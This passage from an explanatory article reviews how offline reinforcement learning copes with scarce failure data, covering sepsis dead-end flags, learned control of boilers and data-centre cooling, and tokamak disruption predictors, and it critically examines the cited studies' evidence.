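| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flags clearly help predict which patients will die. But −0.25 is far from the −1 that defines a dead-end, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a red flag as proof that a patient cannot be saved.

### Did 12% of treatments do harm?

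The study's best-known finding, that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, comes from the 12.2% figure. MIT News reported the figure as about 12% of the treatments given to patients who died.

The evidence is weaker than either statement suggests. The figure covers one treatment per patient, 24 hours before death, so at most 34 treatments. A flag also shows only that the outlook after a treatment was poor, which may be because of the patient's condition. At the same point, 10.6% of the patients were in a flagged state, in which at least half of the 25 options looked dangerous. If some of them were in a true dead-end, no treatment could have worsened their chances of survival.

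To show harm, we need to compare the treatments given with the alternatives. Fatemi and colleagues found that, around the time of patients' first flag, the treatments given had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 options. This is more relevant evidence, but part of the gap would appear even if all 25 treatments were equally good, because the fifth-highest of 25 noisy estimates is usually well above a typical one. Some of the best-looking options may also be doses that doctors rarely gave to such patients.

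### Four to eight hours' warning

Fatemi and colleagues analyzed first flags in test patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. Yellow flags use looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. Slightly more than half of these patients survived (77 survived and 74 died).

The networks' estimates started to fall four to eight hours before the flag. According to the paper, the networks detected the deterioration four to eight hours ahead of observed clinical interventions, and Killian told MIT News that the model was almost eight hours ahead of doctors in recognizing it. But the paper also reports that doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors at the same turning point, which suggests they had already noticed something.

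The networks may even have been responding to the doctors' concern, because the patient's history includes the latest dose, which can reflect that concern. Lining patients up by their first flag also guarantees that the estimates fall somewhat just before it. Each time step is four hours, so the whole lead is only one or two steps.

### When the illness gets the treatment blamed

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. A model can therefore fail to separate the effect of the treatment from that of the illness, as in pneumonia triage, but here the error would make a useful treatment look harmful.

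Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) also ran into this problem with the same method in *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, a study of 7,792 patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. They flagged 8.3% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% among survivors. But the patients who died had received higher doses, which Yang and colleagues attribute to those patients' more complex conditions.

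In one example from Yang and colleagues, a patient received a high dose of vasopressor to stop a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The patient then deteriorated quickly and the alarm went off. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works, but we would expect the same if the dose was right and the patient was already collapsing.

Fatemi and colleagues answer that, before their first flag, the patients who survived and those who died had similar estimates from the networks and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure, and conclude that the two groups were not inherently different. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the patients who died were visibly sicker all along. It doesn't rule out differences missing from the records, or a sudden decline that caused both the higher dose and the death. The paper leaves confounding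 between treatment and outcome to later work.

Two 2026 papers on other treatment policies suggest that the concern is serious. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested five families of offline algorithms with 14 different rewards on 44,894 stroke patients and found no overall benefit. The reward partly measured how ill patients had been at the start, so a policy could seem to improve care by matching the treatment of healthier people. *medR* (2026) warns of "superstitious learning" in intensive care, where a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. It proposes rewarding signs that the patient is stabilising and using survival only to check whether that reward leads to good policies.

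Some deaths also follow a decision to stop treatment. When a patient died, Fatemi and colleagues count the end of the record as death, even if staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. They cite a note about moving a patient to comfort care to support their claim that dead-ends exist. But the note is evidence only that people thought further treatment was useless, and the death that followed can't show whether they were right.

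Policies that recommend doses can learn the same pattern in a more dangerous form. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, warn that a model may copy the withdrawal of treatment during comfort care. One of the two models they tested lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis and guidelines recommend the opposite.

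### The dead-ends it misses

Four hours before death, 22.0% of the patients were in a state with a red flag and another 17.6% were in one with a yellow flag. About 60% had no flag. Some of these unflagged patients may still have been treatable, but many dead-ends probably went undetected.

One likely reason is that the method tends to overestimate values. It assumes that the treatment with the highest estimate will be chosen at each later step, and that estimate is often too high by chance. Suppose all 25 treatments have a true value of −0.5, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about −0.3 on average, and the method uses this figure to estimate values at earlier steps. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that overestimation reduces false alarms but causes more missed dead-ends. They say that doctors can adjust the thresholds,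 and that newer offline algorithms could replace the one they used.

The guarantee also depends on the network assigning true dead-ends values close to −1. If it assigns them −0.25, the red-flag threshold, the maximum probability of choosing a treatment that has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end rises from 20% to 80%.

Overestimation matters most for treatments that nobody tried. A dead-end is a state in which every possible treatment fails, but the records contain only the treatments doctors gave. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* states that its method provably needs exponentially less data than standard ones. Its argument covers a simple table of values that all start at −1, which, as the paper notes, makes every untried treatment look like a dead-end. This is pessimism again, and it would flag an untried cure as well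 as a fatal overdose. A neural network has no such starting point, so its value for an untried treatment depends on how it extrapolates.

### Judging treatments by their worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the method less optimistic. Their networks estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment instead of a single average. The software draws 1,000 values from this distribution and averages the worst, for example the lowest 100. This average, called the conditional value at risk, is never higher than the ordinary average, so a policy that uses it in place of Q_D still obeys the treatment-security rule.

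They also added conservative Q-learning's penalty on treatments missing from the data. On Life-Gate, the new version warned of the dead-end zone three steps earlier on average.

For sepsis they used 6,188 patients from a newer database, MIMIC-IV, with hourly time steps. AUC here measures how well the flags separate patients who died from those who survived:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.663 |
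| With the penalty only | 0.769 |
| With distributions only | 0.774 |
| With both | 0.791 |

The last result is about 20% higher than the first, and warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average. But warnings for survivors also came earlier by a similar amount, and Killian and colleagues acknowledge that a more cautious setting produces more false alarms.

It is unclear why the distributions helped. With these rewards a stay can end only in −1 or 0, so the probability of death determines the whole distribution. If a treatment carries a 6% risk of death, 60 of 1,000 stays should end in death. The average over all 1,000 is then −0.06, and the average over the worst 100 is −0.6. The worst-case average is the same risk on a different scale, at least until it reaches −1. Changing the scale can't improve the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. The gain must come from networks that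 estimate the risk better, and the penalty achieves nearly as much without distributions.

### A log without deaths

Dead-end discovery cannot identify dangerous treatments from a log without failures. If no patient dies, the first reward is zero at every step, so Q_D is zero for every treatment in the log and the rule allows a policy to choose any of them with probability 1. The second network doesn't flag any of them either, because every recorded stay ends in recovery and Q_R is 1 throughout.

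Engineers whose driving log contains no crashes could instead give a reward of −1 whenever a safety driver takes over. The method would then learn which actions make a takeover unavoidable. This is useful if safety drivers step in at the right moments.

A learner with access to a simulator can find dead-ends by reaching them in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) first trains recovery policies only for safety. It then trains a separate policy on the task without considering safety, and the system corrects that policy's actions when they would lead to a dead-end. No simulator of intensive care is accurate enough to make up for the lack of deaths in the records.

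### From flags to patients

None of the sepsis studies tested the flags on patients in treatment. Fatemi and colleagues did not try their method on another hospital's records or ask clinicians to judge its warnings. Yang and colleagues used records from the same Boston hospital. Their records cover 2008 to 2019 and the first study's cover 2001 to 2012, so some patients may appear in both. Yang and colleagues also chose their thresholds on the test patients, which probably makes their results look better than they should. Microsoft states that the project did not study how the information affects doctors' care or patients' outcomes, and that the system is not for clinical use.

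Doctors may also find it hard to benefit from a correct warning. *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, presented in November 2026) describes an experiment in which 228 critical-care physicians each chose treatments for six written cases. AI advice moved their decisions toward its recommendations but did not significantly change the quality of those decisions. The physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when it was given directly and with fewer options. The experiment did not test dead-end flags, which might work differently because they leave the choice of treatment to the doctor.

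## Power plants and data-centre cooling run from their own operating records

A power station's operating records may cover two years without a serious accident, whereas hospital records contain thousands of deaths to learn from. Operators keep temperatures and pressures within a narrow range, alarms alert them when a reading drifts, and if they react too late, an automatic shutdown called a trip stops the equipment before it breaks.

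Engineers have still trained policies on such histories and used them in working plants. One policy advised the operators of coal-fired power stations, and another controlled the cooling of server rooms directly. Published trials of both report safe operation, but the policies may be only partly responsible.

### A simulator learned from the boiler's own log

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Modern units reach a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimate that raising this by half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

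Zhan and colleagues' system, DeepThermal, learns from one to two years of a unit's records. These contain one or two million entries and cover more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, such as air valves. But the records lack variety, because operators follow what the researchers call "stereotyped" strategies. They also lack some information about the hottest parts of the boiler, which sensors can't fully capture.

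To let a policy practise other strategies, they trained a neural network to simulate the boiler. It has three linked parts, for grinding, burning and steam. From the current readings and control settings, it predicts the next readings, the efficiency and any breach of a safety limit. The simulator learned from the same log, so its predictions are least reliable for settings that operators never tried. Zhan and colleagues therefore restrict its use with two filters:

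1. **Sensitivity:** Software makes small random changes to the readings and settings and measures how much the prediction varies. If it varies too much, training discards that simulated step.
2. **Density:** A second network estimates how common this combination of readings and settings is in the log. If it is rare, training keeps the step but reduces its reward r to

r / (1 + κ × (threshold − density))

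With κ = 5, the value used for simulated robots, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward, and a density 1.8 below it cuts the reward to a tenth.

This is a mild form of pessimism, the rule that kept the hopper close to its data. Rewards here are always positive, so a penalised step's reward never falls below zero, and the policy can still choose an untried setting if the simulator predicts a large enough gain. In tests on the halfcheetah robot, looser filters worked better with a varied log and stricter filters worked better with a narrow one. Most plants have narrow logs.

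### Safety limits as a price

DeepThermal's safety limits cover things like furnace pressure, temperature and meeting the demand for power. Breaking one incurs a cost, which experts weight by importance. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected long-run cost is at most l, by maximising

Q_r − λ × (Q_c − l)

where Q_r is the predicted long-run reward and Q_c the predicted long-run cost. The price λ rises as long as the average predicted cost is above l, and falls when it is below.

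Suppose l is 1 and the policy can choose between two settings, one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward of 11 and a cost of 2. At λ = 0.5, the second setting scores higher, 10.5 to 10. Its cost is over the limit, so λ rises, and once λ passes 1 the first setting scores higher.

This approach needs an accurate Q_c and, like dead-end discovery, failures to learn from. If the operators never broke a limit, the policy can learn about breaches only from the simulator, whose training data contained none either. The density filter doesn't help, because it reduces the reward of a rare setting but leaves its predicted cost unchanged. A more cautious design would also raise the predicted cost.

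### Six trials in two power stations

DeepThermal recommends control settings, and an operator decides whether to make each change. It displays each recommended value below the current one, in red if the two are far apart.

Four Chinese power stations installed the system. Zhan and colleagues report six trials at two of them, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The maximum gain in combustion efficiency in each trial ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. In the best trial, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, while the concentration of nitrogen oxides, a pollutant, fell by about 8%.

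Each gain is the difference between the highest efficiency during a trial and the efficiency at its start, and there was no comparison unit running without the advice. Efficiency fluctuates, so the highest value in an hour will usually be above the first one even if nobody changes anything. However, exhaust temperature and other signs of incomplete combustion also improved, which makes a real gain more likely.

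There is less evidence on safety. Zhan and colleagues state that all four plants ran safely, but they don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected. Their only numerical test of the safety limits capped the force in the halfcheetah's joints.

Rejected advice may also be missing from the training data. If an operator ignores a dangerous recommendation, the plant's log records what the operator did instead. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining the policy on new logs every few months, but the policy can't learn from bad recommendations unless engineers also store them.

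### Cooling two server rooms

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let a policy send commands directly to the equipment. They tested it in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China, each with 10 or 11 air-cooling units. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water-valve opening of each unit it controlled. The cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air, had to stay below 25 °C.

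The logs covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). During that time, the units ran under PID controllers, standard feedback devices that correct the gap between a reading and its target. Staff rarely changed the targets, and some fans ran at almost the same speed for long periods. The logs therefore lacked ordinary variation as well as emergencies, and contained little information about the effect of other fan speeds.

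The policy's reward includes penalties for energy use and for warm air. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower saves 27%. The temperature penalty for each cold-aisle sensor is proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Because it starts to grow before the limit, even a log without overheating contains information about which situations are worse.

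### Playing each step backwards

Zhan and colleagues used physics to get more out of the scarce data. They structured the network as a map of the room, linking neighbouring sensors to each other and each sensor to the cooling units near it, so that the network doesn't have to learn the layout from the data.

They also used time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics stay the same if time runs backwards. One network, f, predicts how the room will change in the next step. Another, g, starts from the end of the step and predicts the change back to the beginning. The two changes should cancel out, so training penalises

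‖f(z, a) + g(z + f(z, a), a)‖²

where z is a compressed description of the room and a is the control settings. To take a single temperature as an example, if f predicts a rise of 0.3 °C, g should predict a fall of 0.3 °C. If g predicts a fall of only 0.1 °C, the sum is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04.

Software can calculate this penalty without knowing what really happened, so it also works for settings that nobody tried. The policy's training combines three things:

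- It rewards a high predicted long-run score.
- It penalises distance from the logged action, as in behaviour cloning.
- It penalises actions for which f and g contradict each other.

The last penalty is meant to steer the policy toward unfamiliar settings where the model is at least consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because f and g were trained on the same records and could make the same error. Still, in tests on a small 22-server rig, the policy saved much more energy with the symmetry penalty than without it.

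### Two thousand hours without a violation

The data centre's operator allowed the policy to control only four units per room at first, then six, then all of them. The other units stayed under PID control. The table shows how much less energy the cooling units used, relative to the servers' consumption, than under PID control alone:

| Units controlled by the policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
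| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

These savings cover only the units that blow cold air into the rooms, not the plant that chills the water. In Room A the units drew about 24 kilowatts and the servers about 550, so a saving of 21% is about 5 kilowatts, or less than 1% of the total. The 21% compares a day in November with one in May, but the season probably doesn't explain the saving, because the units' relative energy use also fell clearly in November when the policy took over from the PID controllers.

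Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the temperature or operating limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a violation every 670 hours or so, or about 13 a year in continuous use. The old controllers were safe too. The cold aisles stayed below 25 °C both during a two-week test with the policy running four units and during the following two weeks under PID control.

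None of the reported tests involved a broken fan or a faulty sensor. The closest to an emergency was a test in which the load on one rack of servers dropped sharply and then recovered. The cooling unit controlled by the learned policy adjusted promptly, while a unit under PID control kept its fan speed unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues inspected each policy's outputs on recorded data before using it, and averaged its last five outputs to prevent sudden changes. They do not describe a separate hard temperature limit or an automatic return to PID control, though a commercial data centre presumably has alarms and staff on duty. They also warn that penalties in the reward may not be enough to ensure safety in some special conditions.

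### Google's cooling and a model that ignored the controls

Google began with a system that only gave advice. Evans and Gao (2016) announced its results in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes later criticism that the claim had not been peer reviewed and could not be reproduced.

Two years later, the company let software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. The software rejects any action for which its confidence is low and checks the rest against the operators' limits, and then a local control system checks them again. If the system still violates a limit, it switches automatically to a neutral state, with the old rules as a backup. Operators can take over at any time.

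Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method for a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The fixed rules that generated their historical log left many settings unchanged throughout. A model trained on this log predicted well but often made no use of the control settings. Because the settings hardly varied, conditions such as weather and the building's load were enough to predict the outcome.

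Such a model is useless for choosing settings because it predicts that they make no difference. An ordinary accuracy score didn't reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Engineers expect, for example, that running too many chillers at low load will waste energy.

Choosing the model's inputs more carefully helped, but some effects were still missing. Luo and colleagues then discarded the old log and trained only on data from the AI's own control, although they had only about a tenth as much. In 5% of its decisions, the system deliberately took promising actions whose predicted results were uncertain. It alternated days with the old controller for three months at each site, a better comparison than a before-and-after test. It saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

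Their discovery suggests a possible weakness in DeepThermal's sensitivity filter. If a simulator fails to account for a valve, randomly changing that valve's setting won't change the simulator's predictions, so the filter would treat them as reliable.

### Learned caution or good safeguards?

External safeguards can give a brittle policy a record much like a cautious one's. Luo and colleagues' system had to obey 59 limits on its actions, and software removed any action outside them before the system chose one. Another 24 limits applied to readings such as water temperature, which the system could only predict. It sometimes broke these limits, about as often as the old controller did. After a serious enough violation, the old controller took over automatically.

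DeepThermal's record has the same problem, since it reflects the judgement of the operators as well as the policy.

The data-centre study has better evidence that training mattered. On the rig with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues ran several algorithms for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. CQL, the conservative algorithm that also failed on walker2d, saved energy but did poorly at keeping the cold aisle within the limit. So did CCA, an algorithm designed to learn by trial and error. The new policy never let the temperature exceed the limit. The poor results from CQL and CCA show that the rig did not keep the temperature within the limit under every controller.

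Zhan and colleagues also trained policies with the cold-aisle penalty five and ten times as large. All of them stayed below the limit and used similar amounts of energy. We would expect this if staying close to the logged data kept the aisle cool, as it kept the hopper upright whatever reward it was given. But the original penalty may already have been large enough.

A direct test could run three controllers on a rig where overheating does little harm: the learned policy, a version trained without the cloning and temperature penalties, and one that picks settings at random. Each would run once with its safeguards active and once with them only recording when they would have acted. Some runs should start close to the temperature limit or include a stopped fan, a jammed valve or a sensor stuck at a safe reading.

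If the safeguards are responsible for the good record, all three controllers should be safe while the safeguards are active and break limits when they aren't. A policy with implicit caution should rarely need the safeguards, even after a bad start. A brittle policy should do well in ordinary runs but break limits when something fails.

Operators can do part of this in a working plant by storing every recommendation before a person or a limit changes it, then counting the dangerous ones. None of the papers on these systems reports such a count.

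### What caution costs

Suppose a fan has always run at 78% to 82% of full speed, usually at 80%. Slowing it from 80% to 78% saves about 7% of its power, and slowing it to 70% would save 33%. The log has no data on whether a rack would overheat at 70%, so a policy that stays near past practice is limited to the smaller saving.

Gamble and Gao accepted this trade-off and kept Google's system within a narrow operating range. The system's improvement over past performance still rose from 12% to around 30% in nine months, as its training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. They planned to widen the range later.

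Limits can also be stricter than intended. Luo and colleagues found that their limits sometimes left the AI no permitted action, and that the old controller was taking actions that the AI was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, to relax some of the limits.

DeepThermal's small gains have another explanation besides caution, which is that a boiler already running at 93% efficiency can improve by at most seven percentage points under any policy.

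Engineers can recover some of the performance lost to caution by running small experiments. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 paper from Google, describes a controller that needs no historical log. It makes safe random changes to the settings for a few hours and learns a simple model from the results. The resulting data contain the ordinary variation missing from many plant histories, but no breakdowns.

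### Faults on demand

Engineers can also build a simulator from physical equations and add breakdowns that never appear in a plant's log.

The best-known example is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes a widely used dataset from it, with normal runs and 20 kinds of fault. The faults include the loss of a raw material, a sticking cooling-water valve and a slow drift in the chemical reaction, according to *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026). A later version of the simulator has 28 disturbances. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) adds controls for when each one starts and ends and how strong it is, so an engineer can simulate the same day with and without a stuck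 valve.

Researchers mostly use these runs to develop fault detectors rather than control policies. A common type of detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It can be trained on a log without disasters because it flags readings unlike those it was trained on, though testing it requires examples of faults. But detecting a fault doesn't show an operator how to recover from it, and a policy would need recovery data to learn how.

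Detectors that work in simulation often do badly in real plants. In *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) built a small distillation plant around a two-litre vessel and ran 119 experiments, deliberately causing faults in some and pairing most of the faulty runs with a normal one. Methods that had given them excellent results on simulated Tennessee Eastman data gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on the new plant. The researchers attribute this to the simulated data being much better behaved than real measurements.

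In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detection methods on data from two larger pilot plants. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was consistently best. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) found that the ranking of detectors partly carried over from a simulator to a real facility, but their detection rates did not.

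Records of real faults are therefore valuable, and some companies have begun to share them. *NoBOOM*, a collection of datasets from 2025, includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. Arweiler and colleagues argue that a small plant can reproduce most types of fault that occur in large ones. This makes it practical to cause faults on purpose and record them, because a ruined batch in a two-litre vessel costs little. The results still have to transfer to full-size equipment, where few owners would allow the same experiments.

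## Fusion reactors: predicting disruptions that a new machine cannot afford

Engineers can deliberately ruin a batch in a two-litre vessel to record a fault, but nobody would deliberately damage a fusion reactor for that purpose. Fusion researchers do have records of thousands of disruptions, but from smaller machines than the one they most need to protect.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses strong magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A large electric current also flows through the plasma. In a disruption, the magnetic fields stop holding the plasma in place. The plasma dumps its heat on the walls, and the current can fall from several million amps to zero in a fraction of a second, which puts extreme force on the machine's structure.

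Today's tokamaks run in short experiments called shots and can usually survive a disruption. At JET, a large tokamak in England, 3.4% of shots ended in an unintended disruption in its last years with a carbon wall. *Adaptive High Learning Rate Probabilistic Disruption Predictors from Scratch* (Vega, Murari and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rate rose to just over 10% after a metal wall replaced the carbon one.

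ITER, a reactor under construction in France, will be much larger than existing machines and store far more energy. *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression* (2023) puts ITER's limit at disruptions in 1% of experiments. ITER will have a mitigation system that injects gas or shattered pellets into the plasma, which ends the shot but greatly reduces the damage. Without mitigation, ITER can tolerate no more than a few disruptions.

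The mitigation system needs about 30 milliseconds' warning of a disruption, according to *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* (Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang, 2019). Vega and colleagues say the predictor must also catch at least 95% of disruptions. Physicists can't yet calculate reliably when a disruption will happen, so the warning has to come from a model trained on past shots.

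False alarms matter too, because each one ends a healthy shot. Suppose one shot in 100 would end in a disruption, and a predictor catches 95% of these but also stops 5% of healthy shots. In 1,000 shots it would catch nine or ten disruptions and raise about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

### Borrowing disruptions from other machines

Kates-Harbeck and colleagues trained a neural network on shots from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and tested it on JET, which is larger and stores more energy. Every millisecond, the network reads measurements such as the plasma current and radiated power, combines them with a memory of the shot so far, and outputs a danger score. If the score passes a threshold, an alarm goes off.

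The table shows the AUC on JET shots with the metal wall, counting only warnings at least 30 milliseconds before a disruption. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Neural network | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| DIII-D only | 0.836 | 0.616 |
| DIII-D plus 21 JET shots, five of them disruptive | 0.911 | 0.851 |
| JET shots with the carbon wall | 0.952 | 0.893 |

Disruptions from another machine clearly helped the neural network, and a few from JET itself helped both methods. The gains levelled off after about seven JET disruptions. Seven could be too many for ITER at full power, so Kates-Harbeck and colleagues suggest using simulated shots or real ones at low power or low current.

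The neural network outperformed the older method in unfamiliar conditions, but when the training and test shots both came from DIII-D, the older method did slightly better, at 0.937 against 0.922.

*Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022) reports a similar result for two Chinese machines. A model trained on data from the small tokamak J-TEXT needed only 20 shots from the larger EAST to perform about as well as one trained on 1,896 EAST shots.

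### Normal shots don't travel well

Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, studied which kinds of data are worth borrowing. They used three machines, EAST, DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod, a small American tokamak with a very strong magnetic field. Each took a turn as the "new" machine. These are the AUCs with at least 50 milliseconds' warning:

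| New machine | Trained on the other two | Plus 10 disruptive and 10 normal shots of its own | Trained on all its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.973 |
| DIII-D | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| C-Mod | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.801 |

Among the training mixtures with few EAST disruptions, the one that worked best for EAST combined 20 EAST disruptions, all 5,995 normal EAST training shots and 1,424 disruptions from the other two machines. A model trained on this mixture scored 0.959, nearly as high as one trained on all of EAST's own data, which included 2,301 disruptions.

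Adding the other machines' normal shots made the predictions worse. The same thing happened when Zhu and colleagues cut EAST's normal shots until disruptions were in the majority, so the excess of normal shots wasn't the only cause. They concluded that disruptions contain knowledge that applies across machines, while normal operation is specific to each one.

Internal inductance, which measures how concentrated the current is in the middle of the plasma, tends to rise before a disruption on several machines, but its typical value differs between machines. It averages 1.02 on DIII-D, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and 1.40 on C-Mod. An ordinary C-Mod reading would therefore be unusually high on DIII-D, and a model trained on DIII-D could mistake it for a warning. A model that learned from C-Mod that 1.40 is safe might miss a real warning on DIII-D.

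Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each signal with the machine's own average and spread, but the other machines' normal shots still did harm. The rescaling also requires a stock of shots from the new machine, which ITER won't have on its first day.

### Do disruptions really look alike?

*Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) states the underlying assumption that the mechanism of disruption is the same in all tokamaks. JET's change from a carbon wall to a metal one provides some support. A predictor called APODIS, trained on 246 disruptions with the carbon wall, was used with the metal wall without retraining. It caught 98.36% of disruptions and raised false alarms on 0.92% of normal shots. Normal operation had changed, but APODIS could still recognise the signs of disruption. However, JET's size and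 sensors had stayed the same.

C-Mod is the best evidence against the assumption. Many of its disruptions begin when molybdenum from the metal wall enters the plasma and makes it radiate away its heat, a process that takes at most a few tens of milliseconds. When Zhu and colleagues grouped short stretches of data by similarity, about 40% of C-Mod's pre-disruption stretches were mixed in with normal ones, compared with fewer than 15% of EAST's. Once the model had enough C-Mod data, adding disruptions from the other machines barely helped.

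The assumption holds for some kinds of disruption and fails for others, and nobody knows what mixture ITER will produce. The plasma rings in Zhu and colleagues' three machines have radii between 0.68 and 1.85 metres, while ITER's will be 6.2 metres, and the researchers acknowledge that no existing device fully represents it. Vega and colleagues report that an earlier attempt at transfer between JET and the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade caught only 67% of disruptions in one direction and 69% in the other. Better models have probably reduced that shortfall, but the C-Mod results suggest that some of it comes from the plasmas themselves.

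### Learning after each failure

A new machine's predictor could also learn from that machine's own disruptions as they happen. Dormido-Canto, Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an efficient real-time disruption predictor from scratch on JET*, tested this by replaying 1,237 JET shots, 201 of which ended in disruptions. They replayed the shots in their original order, starting with the first after the metal wall was installed. After each disruption, the software trained a new predictor on the shots so far.

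When the predictors trained on all earlier shots, normal shots greatly outnumbered disruptions, and the predictions were erratic until 24 disruptions had occurred. Training on equal numbers of each made the early predictors more stable, and their results became steady after 42 disruptions. From then on, retraining only after each missed disruption was enough. The system caught 150 of the next 160 disruptions (93.75%), with false alarms on 2.79% of normal shots.

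Forty-two disruptions are far too many for ITER at full power. Vega and colleagues therefore looked for a method that learns faster, and tested it on the same shots:

1. After the first disruption, the software stores one example of danger, taken from the last 32 milliseconds, and one average of all the normal shots so far.
2. During later shots, it checks every 32 milliseconds whether the plasma is closer to the dangerous or the normal examples. It also gives a range for the probability that its answer is right.
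3. If it misses a disruption, it adds that disruption and a new average of normal shots to its examples.

The predictor caught 94% of disruptions after retraining only 12 times, so its final training set had 13 disruptive and 13 non-disruptive examples. The false alarm rate was 4.21%.

This is very little data, but a reactor would still have suffered 13 disruptions without any alarm, counting the first. Others came with too little warning. APODIS gave at least 30 milliseconds' warning of only 87.5% of disruptions, and the new predictor did so for a smaller share. In a set of about 200 disruptions, more than 25 would therefore have left the mitigation system too little time to act, even though the average warning was 654 milliseconds.

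The method also relied on information that a new machine wouldn't have. Vega and colleagues tried 9,893 combinations of measurements on the full set of shots before choosing one. Nearly all of them caught about 94% of disruptions, so choosing in hindsight mainly lowered the false alarm rate, to 4.21%, the lowest of any combination. The candidate measurements came from APODIS, which had been trained on hundreds of earlier disruptions.

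Dormido-Canto and colleagues point out that new tokamaks start with weak magnetic fields and low currents, when disruptions do little harm. ITER could therefore collect many examples of disruptions during this stage. A predictor trained on them may not detect disruptions at full power, which is another transfer problem, but within a single machine.

### An alarm for anything unfamiliar

Another approach needs no examples of disruptions. *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* (Ai, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses a few milliseconds of measurements into 200 numbers. An autoencoder trained only on normal shots reconstructs normal measurements well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error sets off the alarm.

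Training only on normal shots wastes any disruptions that do occur, so they also built a version that can use them. Its training minimises

- the error, for a normal sample
- α / error, for a sample from just before a disruption

where α sets how much the disruptions count. With α = 1, a pre-disruption sample with an error of 2 adds 0.5 to the total, and one with an error of 10 adds only 0.1. Training therefore makes the network worse at rebuilding dangerous samples, which makes them easier to detect. If there are no disruptions yet, only the first part applies.

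In a follow-up study, Ai, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak*, moved this detector from J-TEXT to EAST, treating EAST as a new machine. They replayed 350 EAST shots in order and retrained after each one. The table shows the average error on one shot that ended in a disruption:

| EAST shots used in training | Normal part of the shot | Just before the disruption |
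|---|---|---|
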